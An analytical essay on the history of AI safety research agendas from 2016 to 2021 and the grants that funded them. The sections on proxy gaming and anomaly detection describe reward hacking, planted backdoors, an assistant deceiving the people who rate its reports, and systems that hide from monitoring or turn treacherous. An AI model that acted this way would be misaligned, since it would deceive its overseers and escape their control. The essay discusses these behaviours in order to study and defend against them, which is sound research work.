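The problems that the 2016 agenda presented as new also had precedents. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had informally discussed side effects under the name "low impact agents", and theorists concerned with very advanced AI had studied how an agent might tamper with its own reward. The agenda thus applied the name of safety to old machine-learning problems and also recast old worries about superintelligence as everyday problems, such as a cleaning robot breaking a vase or wasting bleach. This second change is harder to dismiss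 as renaming, since it came with experiments that the earlier theoretical discussions had mostly lacked.

### Why the authors wrote it

Besides describing the scattered literature and the "middle space" he wanted to fill, Amodei told Baum that much of the earlier work was old and needed updating for neural networks that could see, recognise speech and play games. He had also become interested in reinforcement learning because it put software in direct control of physical things, such as the power systems in Google's data centres.

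Amodei was open about wanting to make the subject respectable to his colleagues. He thought critics of long-term AI risk, such as the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, mainly objected to its vagueness, and that the paper had posed the problem so that "you can actually sit down and write a paper on it". Etzioni had told a reporter that these were "the right people asking the right questions". Amodei described his disagreement with people focused on long-term risk as tactical. He was glad someone was thinking about extreme scenarios, and he thought an extremely powerful system with the same five problems would lead to some of those scenarios. But he wanted problems he could test, partly solve and test again.

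The launch announcements emphasized different things. Olah called the problems "minor issues today" that would matter for future systems, and acknowledged that machine-learning researchers had already thought quite a bit about most of them. OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) called them "very practical" and mentioned that some were already making their way into OpenAI Gym, the company's collection of test environments. Both descriptions are defensible, and the ambiguity was probably useful, because a researcher could work on distribution shift under the same agenda whether the motive was self-driving cars or superintelligence.

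Some of the authors already had close ties to people worried about long-term risk. According to Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety research in these years, Amodei and his co-author Jacob Steinhardt joined Holden Karnofsky, who worked there, at a 2013 meeting with MIRI about the institute's strategy. When the agenda came out, Karnofsky wrote on Open Philanthropy's website that four of its authors were friends and technical advisors of the organisation. He also recommended the agenda as a guide to the research Open Philanthropy would be most excited to fund. A grant from the Future of Life Institute supported another author, Paul Christiano, according to the paper's acknowledgments.

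These ties are evidence against the simple explanation that machine-learning researchers noticed a gap in their own literature and filled it. At least some of the authors had been thinking about advanced AI for years and chose problems that their colleagues would recognise. The ties don't show that the practical framing was a disguise, and Amodei discussed the long-term connection freely in public.

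### Other lists, other choices

The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* of 2014 had started from nearly the opposite principle. It favoured problems that were "tractable, uncrowded" and could not be left for later AI systems to solve. A group that looks for uncrowded problems will mostly avoid relabeling, because many researchers already work on problems with an established literature.

In May 2016, seven weeks before *Concrete Problems* appeared, MIRI (2016) announced that half its research team would turn to a new agenda based on machine learning. One reason was that this work had "more obvious connections" to mainstream AI than MIRI's research on logic and game theory, which would make collaboration easier. MIRI thanked Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt for discussions, so the two agendas were not independent.

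*New paper*, a July 2016 MIRI post, contrasts how the two agendas chose their problems. MIRI's older agenda started with the problems people understood least, since those might change researchers' overall understanding. Amodei and colleagues started with the long-term problems most applicable to current systems, because these were "the easiest to connect to existing work by the AI research community". MIRI was describing this choice rather than criticizing it, and its newsletter had called the rival agenda "very promising". But researchers who choose problems for their connection to existing work will tend to choose ones that somebody is already working on, which makes the agenda easier to adopt and its effect harder to detect.

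The July post also matches topics across the three agendas. Distribution shift, side effects, reward hacking and scalable oversight have rough counterparts on MIRI's lists. Safe exploration, which had the largest existing literature of the five, has no counterpart there.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) set out MIRI's new agenda in full. It illustrated its version of distribution shift with a well-known parable in which an army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the American ones on cloudy days, so the network learns to recognise the weather. Taylor and colleagues wanted a system that detects when its examples fit two explanations and queries a person about which is right. They said the underlying technical challenge was the same as in *Concrete Problems*.

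Taylor and colleagues wanted a stricter standard of success, though, such as a guarantee that a system makes no significant mistakes at all after a certain period. The existing method of conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers that contains the right one about 95% of the time, provided that new cases resemble the old ones closely enough. That would satisfy many hospitals and nearly all advertisers. Taylor and colleagues considered it insufficient because even one error by a very powerful system might be too many. The safety motive here changes only what counts as an answer to the same question. This would be a form of redirection if researchers took the stricter standard seriously.

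*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Ortega and colleagues, 2017), from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, added adversaries to the problems grouped under safety. It introduced a set of small simulated worlds, each with a reward that the program can see and a hidden score for how the designers want it to behave. If the two are the same and the program still does badly, the paper calls the problem one of robustness, a category that includes safe exploration, distribution shift and adversaries. If they differ, it calls the problem one of specification, which includes side effects and reward hacking.

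A year later, Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and others on DeepMind's safety team expanded this into specification, robustness and assurance. Specification now meant matching a system's behaviour to its operators' true intentions. Robustness meant staying within safe limits despite unusual or hostile inputs, by either preventing failures or recovering from them. Assurance covered ways to monitor a running system and interrupt it if necessary. This framework made adversarial inputs, which Amodei and colleagues had left mostly to security researchers, a standard part of safety research.

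Some problems fit more than one of the new categories. A robot that acts skilfully in a new building but pursues the wrong goal is affected by distribution shift, and its failure also looks like a specification problem.

Some writers on safety in these years did not tone down the long-term concern. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) is organised around artificial general intelligence (AGI), with sections on when it might arrive and what problems it might cause. Others doubted that reliability needed a name of its own. DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that work on robust AI is part of building AI, just as keeping a bridge standing is part of designing it. On this view, competent engineers should do such work anyway and the label adds little. In 2016, Amodei had the impression that too few engineers had been doing this work, at least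 until recently.

### Raji and Dobbe's criticism

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024) compares the agenda with real failures. The short workshop paper went online in 2024, but its newest references are from 2020. It covers three of the five problems (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight) and concludes that the agenda's vocabulary describes some of what went wrong but puts too much weight on what developers control.

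Their most striking cases are two fatal car crashes, discussed under safe exploration. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona away from a crosswalk. The car's software had failed to identify her, and the human operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved but rarely did, and US investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In the other crash, in Florida in 2016, a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have braked but relied too much on the system.

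These crashes are poor examples of safe exploration. Amodei and colleagues used the term for a program that tries uncertain actions to learn from them, and neither car was doing that when it crashed. Raji and Dobbe stretch the term to cover any company that tests unfinished products on public roads. The crashes look more like distribution shift, which Raji and Dobbe did not examine. The 2016 agenda had warned that a safety check, such as whether a vision system "believes this route is clear", could fail silently on unfamiliar data, which is close to what happened in Florida.

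But the warning addresses only part of what went wrong in each crash. Amodei and colleagues treated human oversight mainly as a scarce resource. They worried that people would be too slow or too expensive to consult, not that a person in the driver's seat, able to brake, would be watching a phone. Better detection of unfamiliar inputs might have saved both victims. Managers who checked on their drivers might have saved them too, but the agenda's three categories don't cover management.

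As examples of side effects, Raji and Dobbe discuss a lawsuit over private viewing records that Netflix exposed in a contest to improve its recommendations, the low pay of workers who label training data, and the energy that large models use. Most of these harms fall outside the agenda's definition of an accident because the companies could foresee them. Amodei and colleagues had also named privacy as a separate problem, but they described avoiding side effects as a stand-in for avoiding harm to other people's interests. Their proposed methods assume a designer who wants to avoid that harm, and Raji and Dobbe are right that this assumption is sometimes false.

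The case they use for scalable oversight supports the agenda better than they suggest. A cancer centre in Texas spent $62 million over five years on IBM's Watson, which was supposed to recommend treatments. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so Watson was trained on guidelines and journal articles. Regulators then approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors' guidelines for lung cancer changed, but four cases were too few to change Watson's recommendations. Amodei and colleagues described nearly the same problem, training on an available substitute for what really matters, though they were thinking of expense rather than legal limits.

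Raji and Dobbe also called for researchers to check their safety problems against real cases, and the agenda's text strongly supports their criticism. Its main example is an imaginary robot, and most of its proposed experiments use video games or simulations. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, later made a similar complaint about an international report on AI safety. Amodei did have a real case in mind in 2016. He told Baum that his concern had grown after Google's photo software labelled Black people as gorillas, which he attributed partly to training data of mostly white faces. The agenda says only that such errors "can be harmful or offensive".

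## What did "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" gather up in 2021, and what did it add?

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* came out five years after *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, listed more problems and defined the subject more broadly. Dan Hendrycks, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote it with Nicholas Carlini of Google, John Schulman of OpenAI and Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley. Schulman and Steinhardt had also helped write the 2016 paper.

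Hendrycks and colleagues define ML safety research as machine-learning research meant to make "the adoption of ML more beneficial", with an emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme events. The first part of that definition would cover nearly any useful research. They narrow it by concentrating on problems that more capable systems would make worse, or that would otherwise get harder during the 2020s. They support work on privacy, fairness and policy but leave it out of their agenda. Unlike the 2016 agenda, which was limited to accidents, theirs includes deliberate harm.

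### The four areas

"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" sorts problems into four areas: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which an earlier version called external safety. An appendix uses a wet floor as an analogy. Systemic safety is like drying the floor faster with a fan, because it changes the surroundings. Monitoring is like heeding a warning sign. Robustness is like being young, since a fall harms a young adult less than an elderly one. The example leaves out alignment, which would be a floor that isn't slippery to begin with.

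Robustness covers rare events and adversaries. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate rare events with the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading systems overreacted to odd market movements and erased a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes. They also describe stop signs a driver should ignore, such as one printed on a shirt or one a traffic officer is holding upside down. Each case is rare, but there are so many kinds that a self-driving car will keep encountering new ones.

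Monitoring covers anomaly detection, outputs that represent what a model knows, and hidden functions. The outputs should be calibrated, and they should be honest, meaning that the model asserts only what it believes. One kind of hidden function is a backdoor, which an attacker plants during training. For example, a face recogniser guarding a building might work normally but admit anyone wearing a certain piece of jewellery. Another kind emerges without anyone training the model specifically for it, as when GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model, gained the ability to do arithmetic as it grew.

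Alignment covers five problems. The first is value learning, which tries to measure things like wellbeing that are harder to count than clicks. The second is getting a system to act on the values it has learned, and Hendrycks and colleagues note that sociopaths can know what is moral without being moved by it. The third is proxy gaming, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure. The fourth is value clarification, which would use AI to help people work out which goals they should have. The last is unintended consequences, such as a recommender system that addicts its users although neither they nor its designers wanted that.

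Systemic safety applies machine learning to the setting in which AI systems operate. Hendrycks and colleagues propose using it to improve defences against cyberattacks and to build tools that help political leaders forecast events and notice considerations they have missed. They argue that nuclear weapons worked reliably during the Cold War but still became very dangerous because of misunderstanding and political turbulence.

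All five problems from 2016 appear in this list. Distribution shift became part of robustness, reward hacking became proxy gaming, and side effects became part of unintended consequences. Safe exploration and scalable oversight no longer have their own headings but appear as suggestions, such as teaching agents to obey constraints or building systems that verify claims people can't check quickly. Hendrycks and colleagues claim novelty mainly for the hazards of emergent capabilities in large models and for the systemic area.

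"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" bases its case for starting early on ordinary safety engineering, which requires no opinion about superintelligence. It cites a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. It also blames competitive pressure for the design of Boeing's 737 MAX, whose two crashes within five months killed 346 people.

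### Old fields, changed fields and new problems

The paper mixes requests for more of the existing research with requests for different research, sometimes within one paragraph. The table lists the two kinds of request separately, so adversarial robustness and calibration each appear twice.

| Direction | Earlier work | What the paper asks for |
|---|---|---|
| **Active fields taken in largely unchanged** | | |
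| Standard adversarial defences | Among the most researched topics | Better training methods and guarantees |
| Calibration on ordinary test data | Many papers | Further improvement |
| Backdoor detection | Established attacks and defences | Better detectors, and ways to clean a model |
| Malware and intrusion detection | Long-running security research | Better detectors |
| **Active fields asked to change course** | | |
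| Adversarial robustness | Mostly very small changes to inputs | Visible attacks and attacks nobody has specified in advance |
| Distribution shift | Mostly tests of classifiers | Extreme shifts, and agents that skilfully do the wrong thing |
| Calibration | Mostly single answers on familiar data | Unfamiliar data and freely written answers |
| Anomaly detection | Mostly flagging unfamiliar inputs | Detecting misuse, and explaining and ranking alarms |
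| **Problems with little earlier literature** | | |
| Emergent hazardous capabilities | Scattered surprises in large models | Ways to predict, find and remove them |
| Honest outputs | Early work on false or inconsistent answers | Models that assert only what they believe |
| Power-seeking | A little, mostly theoretical | Ways to detect and reduce it |
| Value clarification | Almost none | Systems that can do moral philosophy |

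Hendrycks and colleagues call robustness a long-standing challenge and describe anomaly detection as "actively studied" under the names of out-of-distribution detection, open-set detection and one-class learning. They also rate how neglected each of their twelve problems is, on a scale of one to three dots. One dot means the problem is among the ten most researched topics at leading conferences, and only adversarial robustness receives it. Value clarification, unintended consequences and machine learning for cybersecurity receive three dots, and the other eight problems receive two.

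These rough ratings measure attention at machine-learning conferences, so a problem can be rated neglected without being new. In cybersecurity, for example, researchers had been using machine learning to detect intruders for well over a decade, and the paper cites a 2010 study of such systems. The table therefore places malware and intrusion detection among the existing fields. Automatic repair of insecure code, which Hendrycks and colleagues also propose, is more plausibly recent.

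The middle rating can also hide differences within a problem. Calibration and honesty share a two-dot rating because the paper treats both as ways to make outputs representative. In a 2022 post written with a collaborator, Hendrycks gave calibration one dot because many people were working on it and honesty three because it was a new area. The 2021 paper also supports this split, citing eight papers on calibration for typical test data but only one for data unlike the training data, which it calls the greater challenge.

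"Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" calls most clearly for a change of course on adversarial robustness. Most researchers were studying attacks that could change an input only by a limited amount, such as a maximum shift in each pixel. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this as a useful simplification but warn against relying too heavily on any one. They point out that malware only needs to evade the detector, not to look almost identical to a harmless program. Similarly, someone uploading a stolen image can rotate it to get past a copyright filter.

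Security researchers had criticized the focus on tiny changes for years. Biggio and Roli called it a misconception in 2017, and Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Justin Gilmer, Ian Goodfellow and others in support of a broader approach. The 2021 agenda therefore supported an existing criticism. If researchers later moved to larger and stranger attacks, the agenda would be only one of several possible causes.

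Outside network security, older anomaly detectors mostly looked for faults and unfamiliar objects. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" adds the goal of catching people who use an AI system to plan cyberattacks or develop weapons. These users have a reason to try something new, because familiar misuse is easier to recognise and block. The paper also proposes that detectors help operators trace the cause of an alarm and decide whether it matters.

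Of all the directions in the table, power-seeking gets the least coverage in the 2021 paper. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" mentions it in part of one sentence, as an example of a goal that might emerge because it is useful for many other goals. In the 2022 post, it became the first topic and received three dots, with "just a handful of people working on this". The paper covers emergent capabilities much more fully. It proposes scanning large models for abilities such as running malicious code, and testing the scanners by planting hidden functions for them to find.

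### Why a learned reward needs adversarial robustness

An appendix to the paper marks work on all twelve problems as reducing both near-term and future risks. The connection to more powerful AI is fairly direct for a new problem like emergent capabilities, but the claim needs an argument for an old one like adversarial robustness, because it isn't obvious how protecting an image classifier from altered pixels would help control a much more capable system.

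The argument begins with the fact that what people value is hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for wellbeing, so designers might train a neural network to estimate how good an outcome is. If U(a) is the network's score for a plan a, and V(a) is the plan's true value, then U(a) = V(a) + e(a), where e(a) is the network's error. This error may be small on the examples the network learned from and large elsewhere.

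The designers then use a second system, the agent, to search for the plan with the highest U(a). A plan can score highly because it is good or because the network overrates it. A thorough search is likely to find the overrated plans, even though deception is not the agent's goal.

Suppose the network scores good plans at 9 or below, but one plan in 1,000 is terrible and wrongly scored at 10. An agent that picks a plan at random will choose one of these terrible plans 0.1% of the time. An agent that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 random plans will choose one about 63% of the time, and with 5,000 plans, over 99% of the time. The network's 99.9% accuracy gives little protection because picking the highest score favors the plans it wrongly scores at 10.

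An agent searches for a plan that the scoring network rates too highly, much as an attacker looking for an adversarial example searches for an input that a network gets wrong in a useful way. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that learned rewards need adversarial robustness and that designers should regularly test them for exploitable loopholes. AIhub's *Unsolved ML safety problems* (2021), a blog version of the paper, says that learning a proxy for human values isn't enough if optimizers have an incentive to game it.

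The 2016 agenda had already mentioned that a robot might exploit adversarial weaknesses in its reward function. The 2021 paper made this a general reason to count work on the adversarial robustness of any kind of model as safety research.

The argument is sound, but it supports studying large and unforeseen attacks much better than it supports improving results on the standard problem, where the attacker must stay within a small distance of an ordinary input. An agent choosing a plan has no such limit. A guarantee that a score won't jump when each pixel changes by two steps out of 255 doesn't stop the network from overrating a completely different plan.

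In his 2022 post, Hendrycks gave a different reason for studying images. Gradient-based attacks are extremely strong against image classifiers and weaker against text models, so images give researchers practice against a powerful optimizer. He also listed objections, including that little knowledge seemed to transfer between images and text, and that most research ignored unforeseen attacks and large distortions.

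The paper's examples of proxy gaming don't test this connection. One is a boat-racing program that earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and hitting other boats. Another is a story about a governor of Delhi who paid for dead cobras, which led people to breed cobras for the bounty. Both show that optimizers exploit bad measures. But neither the game's score nor the bounty was a neural network's estimate of human values, so making a network adversarially robust would not have fixed either measure.

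Robustness also doesn't ensure that a system serves a good goal. A network might reliably estimate how long people will watch a video and resist every attempt to fool it, but a company could still use it to addict people. Hendrycks and colleagues treat this as a separate problem, value learning.

### How anomaly detectors might catch deception

The paper's main argument for counting anomaly detection as work on advanced AI involves systems that learn from human approval. Suppose people reward an AI assistant whenever they like its report on a task. The assistant can earn approval by doing the task well or by making a poor result look good. If the second is easier and people don't notice, training will reward it. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that the system need not be malicious, since deception may help it maximise approval.

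Asking people to check reports more carefully may not help, because the dangerous ones are convincing. An anomaly detector trained on the assistant's normal activity offers a second check. It might raise an alarm at an unexplained change to a file unrelated to the task, even if it was trained on no examples of deception. The alarm can trigger a safe fallback or bring in a person to decide whether to stop the agent.

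This depends on deception being unusual. If the assistant exaggerated its results throughout training and the detector learned from that period, exaggeration is part of the detector's baseline. A capable system might also learn to hide. Hendrycks and colleagues give two precedents. In one experiment, digital organisms evolved to detect monitoring and "play dead" until it ended, and Volkswagen designed cars to evade emissions tests.

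So a detector meant to catch deception must itself withstand an adversary. In the 2022 post, Hendrycks acknowledged that researchers were "only slightly focused" on this version of anomaly detection. Existing detectors also had more basic problems. According to the 2021 paper, those for large images still couldn't reliably recognise random noise as anomalous if they hadn't seen it before.

False alarms are another difficulty, especially if deception is rare. Suppose an assistant takes a million actions, 10 of them deceptive, and a detector catches 95% of deceptive actions while wrongly flagging 5% of normal ones. Operators would get about 50,000 false alarms and 9 or 10 real ones. For one alarm in ten to be real, the detector could flag no more than about 1 in 12,000 normal actions. Hendrycks and colleagues ask for detectors that miss little and rarely raise false alarms, because operators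 who get too many false alarms will stop paying attention.

Some critics quoted in the 2022 post thought the approach would help too late, since detecting a rogue system is of little use once nobody can stop it. Hendrycks and his co-author hoped for detectors that would give substantial warning, including tripwires for systems that nobody yet considered safe. That goal is reasonable, but it calls for a more ambitious research programme than sorting familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones.

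In the 2022 post, Hendrycks and his co-author also wrote that proxy gaming is "not clearly an area in its own right". They thought that, for the moment, it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent functions, applied to systems that make a series of decisions. In 2021 proxy gaming had been a separate problem under alignment, with its own rating, but in practice it had mostly been a reason to study other problems on the list, two of which had large existing literatures. The bridging arguments alone aren't enough to establish whether progress on those problems helped with proxy gaming.

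### Written for academics

The 2022 post is part of *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series on how machine-learning researchers could help reduce existential risk from AI. In the post, Hendrycks and his co-author explain that the 2021 paper was for academics, many of whom "would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk". They then go through many of the same problems, explicitly giving that risk as the reason to work on them.

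The two texts give different motives for working on the same problems. The 2021 paper explains backdoors with the face recogniser and the jewellery, while the 2022 post connects them to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it can no longer be stopped. The paper calls for anomaly detectors that warn operators and catch misuse, and the post adds rogue AI and engineered pathogens to the list of things to detect. But for specific project ideas on many of these problems, the post refers readers back to the paper, so a researcher worried about extinction and one worried about a hospital's software could start from the same list of experiments.

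When the paper came out, Hendrycks was open about its strategy, at least with people who followed safety research. In the Alignment Newsletter's *Concrete ML safety problems and their relevance to x-risk*, he summarised the paper as an attempt to make the case for safety to the wider field. He said he would try to win researchers over "with interesting problems" instead of arguments about the philosophy of alignment, and try to make safety work a source of prestige.

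He argued that agendas concerned only with artificial general intelligence would not attract enough people in time, and that researchers who ignored existing risks would be even less likely to prepare for unfamiliar ones. A large community could also make safety methods cheaper and accumulate the many small improvements he thought reliable systems would need. He did not believe a few researchers devoted to existential risk could produce all of these alone.

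These statements are good evidence that Hendrycks wanted to redirect and recruit researchers, and they make it unlikely that he used the safety label only to promote work already under way. They are not evidence that he succeeded. They are also weaker evidence of the motives of Carlini, Schulman and Steinhardt, who did not write the series and may have had other reasons for joining the paper.

The paper left the longer-term concern partly visible. Its main text doesn't use the word "existential", but it discusses AI systems that might deceive people or seek power, and an appendix rates problems by whether they reduce the risk of "permanent catastrophes". A careful reader could have worked out what this meant, but it was also possible to read quickly, take up an interesting problem in calibration and miss the concern. Hendrycks seems to have found that acceptable.

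### Safety without general capabilities

*Pragmatic AI Safety* proposed that safety research should improve safety without raising general capabilities, such as accuracy across many tasks, reasoning, planning and following clear instructions. The 2021 paper had not stated this rule. Hendrycks and his co-author called capability gains that result from safety work "capabilities externalities". They worried that these gains would bring dangerous systems closer, and that the effect would grow as more researchers joined.

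The rule is meant to be empirical. A researcher who claims to have improved safety should also measure general capabilities, and show that safety improved more than the usual relationship between the two would predict. Hendrycks and his co-author give the example of image classifiers, which tend to get better at anomaly detection, or spotting unfamiliar images, as their ordinary accuracy rises. A method that only makes a classifier more accurate will therefore seem to improve anomaly detection too. To count as a safety improvement, the method should produce a classifier that detects anomalies better than others of the same accuracy.

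The same plot was also a reason to think that separate safety work was necessary. If the trend continued to perfect accuracy, a classifier would rank a familiar image above an unfamiliar one only about 88% of the time. This extrapolates from one kind of test, and later research measured the relationship between safety and capabilities much more widely.

Whether a result passes the rule can depend on the measure used. The Brier score, a common measure of probabilities, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Lower scores are better. A model that always reports 73% confidence and is right 73% of the time scores 0.73 × 0.27² + 0.27 × 0.73², or about 0.20. A model that always reports 90% and is right 90% of the time scores 0.09. Both are perfectly calibrated, so the improvement comes entirely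 from accuracy. Hendrycks and his co-author advise safety researchers not to use the Brier score as their main measure of calibration, and to prefer measures like expected calibration error, which is zero for both models.

The rule excludes spending years making systems more capable in order to study their safety later. It also excludes much of the work that others considered safety research, such as teaching a model which summaries people prefer, because people prefer the work of smarter models. Hendrycks and his co-author wanted models to learn more basic values instead, such as wellbeing and impartiality, which they thought would carry less information about how to do tasks well.

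The 2022 post divided truthfulness into accuracy, calibration and honesty, and accepted only the last two as safety goals. It excluded accuracy because reducing a model's false statements by increasing its knowledge is a gain in capabilities. This conflicts with part of the 2021 paper, which had put honesty and truthfulness under one heading and suggested training models not to repeat misconceptions. For value clarification, the 2021 paper had proposed starting with a system that could do well in a philosophy olympiad, but the 2022 post warned against improving general research or reasoning ability in the process.

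Older fields satisfy the rule most easily. Many calibration methods, like Platt scaling, adjust a finished model's confidence without changing its answers. Most research on anomaly detection looks for better warning signals from a fixed model. Adversarial training of image classifiers usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Researchers had developed all of these for their own reasons, and the rule gave them another reason to be called safety research, one that learning from human preferences did not have.

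But a method can pass because it makes a model worse. Hendrycks and his co-author list the large loss of accuracy from adversarial training among the criticisms of that field, since developers may refuse to use a defence that does this to their product. They also concede that safety helps sell products, so even a pure safety improvement could lead companies to deploy AI sooner. They judge this effect very small compared with that of working on capabilities directly, but they do not measure it.

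## Did money, workshops and careers follow the safety label?

Hendrycks hoped to win researchers over with interesting problems, but they also need salaries, students and somewhere to present their work. From 2015, a few funders paid for these under the name of AI safety. Much of the money for the older machine-learning problems went to people already working on them.

### The 2015 grants

The first large sum came a year before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In January 2015, Elon Musk pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which then invited proposals for keeping AI "robust and beneficial". Nearly 300 teams applied. The institute chose 37 and planned to give them about $7 million, according to its *$11M AI safety research program launched*, though its *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* later put the first round at $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy contributed $1,186,000 and described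 the competition as the first to seek out mainstream academic work on the subject. Open Philanthropy already considered robustness to changed contexts and calibration promising directions, so the 2016 agenda doesn't fully explain funders' interest in these topics.

Only part of the money went to machine learning. The institute recommended $1.5 million for a policy centre led by Nick Bostrom, and other grants covered law, economics and autonomous weapons. Excluding the centre, the average grant was about $140,000 for up to three years. Many of the three-year projects received around $60,000 a year, which Open Philanthropy noted was less than it would expect to spend on one graduate student.

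The small budgets may also have affected who applied. The institute told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance. Open Philanthropy thought this pressure and the length of the application might have led some strong applicants to withdraw, and might partly explain why deep learning was under-represented among the winners.

One of the funded projects shows how easily existing research could fit the safety label. Stefano Ermon proposed probabilistic reasoning software that would certify how accurate its answers were. Approximate methods usually lack such a guarantee, and researchers in automated reasoning had good reason to want one whether or not they worried about advanced AI. His summary mentions self-driving cars and ends with a promise of safer autonomous agents, but the technical problem would be the same without that promise.

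In a 2017 review of the grants, Open Philanthropy tried to estimate what would have happened without them. It judged nine projects promising and unlikely to have gone ahead otherwise, and named another four as particularly likely to help the field grow. It thought at least some of the six policy projects would probably have happened anyway, and that eight grantees from the effective altruism community would probably have pursued similar work. It had low confidence in these judgments because it had not evaluated the projects in depth.

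In the review, Open Philanthropy also admits to a growing worry about proposals that "nominally address issues relevant to AI safety" but continue work the researchers would have done anyway, which is relabeling. The admission deserves some weight because Open Philanthropy had helped pay for these projects and would have preferred to report a success. But the review names no projects and gives no count.

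Dario Amodei, who was advising Open Philanthropy, changed which safety proposals got funded. He joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten advanced and four received grants. Open Philanthropy believed that none of the ten would have advanced without him. A year later, Amodei and his co-authors published their own list of what safety researchers should study.

### Fellowships and robustness grants

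In 2018, Open Philanthropy began a fellowship for doctoral students in machine learning. The amounts listed in its *Open Phil AI Fellowship* total about $7.5 million for the 33 students in the classes of 2019 to 2022, or roughly $45,000 a year per student for five years.

Applications for Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship grew quickly. In 2019 it chose eight fellows from more than 175 applicants. *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* reports that it chose ten from more than 380 in 2020. In 2021 it chose four from 397. The safety label evidently no longer deterred several hundred students, or at least not enough to outweigh five years of funding. But Open Philanthropy selected fellows partly for their interest in the long-term effects of AI, so the people it chose already had some sympathy with its aims.

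The fellowship funded people more than topics. Only a few of the ten profiles from 2020 mention robustness or reliability. Cody Coleman worked on making machine learning cheaper, and Stanislav Fort's interests ranged from the theory of deep learning to X-ray astronomy. Open Philanthropy asked fellows to think about which research would be most valuable and introduced them to each other at gatherings once or twice a year. Any effect on their research or careers might appear years later, in a choice of thesis chapter or job.

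The grants for adversarial robustness were much more specific. Around 2021, Open Philanthropy funded at least seven researchers for this work. Most of the money came from Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. Good Ventures' *University of Southern California — Adversarial Robustness Research* describes the August 2021 grant to Robin Jia, which also covered out-of-distribution generalization, or performing well on unfamiliar data. Longterm Wiki, a site that collects grant records, reproduces the funder's text for the grant to Shibani Santurkar.

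| Researcher | University | Sum | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksander Madry | MIT | $1,430,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Dimitris Tsipras | Stanford | $330,792 | Open Philanthropy |
| Shibani Santurkar | Stanford | $330,792 | Longterm Wiki |
| David Wagner | UC Berkeley | $330,000 | Open Philanthropy |
| Robin Jia | Southern California | $320,000 | Good Ventures |
| Cihang Xie | UC Santa Cruz | $265,000 | Open Philanthropy |
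| Aditi Raghunathan | UC Berkeley | $87,829 | Open Philanthropy |

The total is about $3.1 million. All seven descriptions give the purpose as adversarial robustness research "as a means to improve AI safety", a concise example of relabeling. Jia's also includes his second topic.

Five of the seven recipients came from two laboratories that had worked on robustness for years. Madry's group had published one of the best-known methods of adversarial training in 2017, and Tsipras and Santurkar were his former doctoral students. Jia and Raghunathan had studied under Percy Liang at Stanford. By 2021, adversarial robustness was the only problem on Hendrycks and colleagues' list that they rated as one of the most researched in machine learning. A funder that mainly wanted to draw people to a neglected problem would probably have chosen a different one.

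The case for the grants is better. Four of them supported early-career researchers, who have more freedom to change direction and less money of their own. A later grant of $114,000 to Xie, which Open Philanthropy said would help support two graduate students, could have brought in people who aren't named in the grant records.

### Four researchers before and after their grants

Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who already worked on anomaly detection, received $200,000 from the Future of Life Institute to work on "unknown unknowns", things a system's designers did not anticipate. Kumar (2016) reports in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich* that Dietterich's team spent part of the first year rebuilding its benchmarks for anomaly detectors, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier journal draft. The team would very likely have done this without the grant.

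But Dietterich's team also took on the harder problem of setting an anomaly detector's alarm threshold to catch, for example, 99% of unfamiliar objects without labelled examples of them. In a later interview published with Kumar's profile, Dietterich described a method that does this if the user supplies a high enough estimate of how common unfamiliar objects are. Such a guarantee matters most when a single missed object could kill someone. In 2015 he said that the grant would "launch" work on unknown unknowns. That claim is plausible for part of the project, although grantees often say such things.

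Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, records that Liang received $255,160 from the same competition for a project called "Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness". Open Philanthropy supported him in 2017 and again in 2021, with $1.5 million over three years. Longterm Wiki's *Stanford University — AI Alignment Research (2021)* gives the purpose of the later grant as "AI safety and alignment", including a pipeline for younger researchers. The name of the funded work changed more clearly than its content, since the 2021 description is broad enough that it could cover a new research programme or the old one with more students.

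Aditi Raghunathan, one of those students, was in the second year of her doctorate with Liang when she became a fellow in 2018. According to Open Philanthropy, she already wanted to make machine-learning systems provably reliable against adversaries. Open Philanthropy then supported her postdoctoral work on adversarial robustness at Berkeley, and after she became a professor at Carnegie Mellon, it gave $343,235 over three years for her research on adversarial examples. Her topic barely changed across three universities. The money may still have mattered if she would otherwise have left the topic for something more fashionable or better paid, but we can't tell that from a record of her topics.

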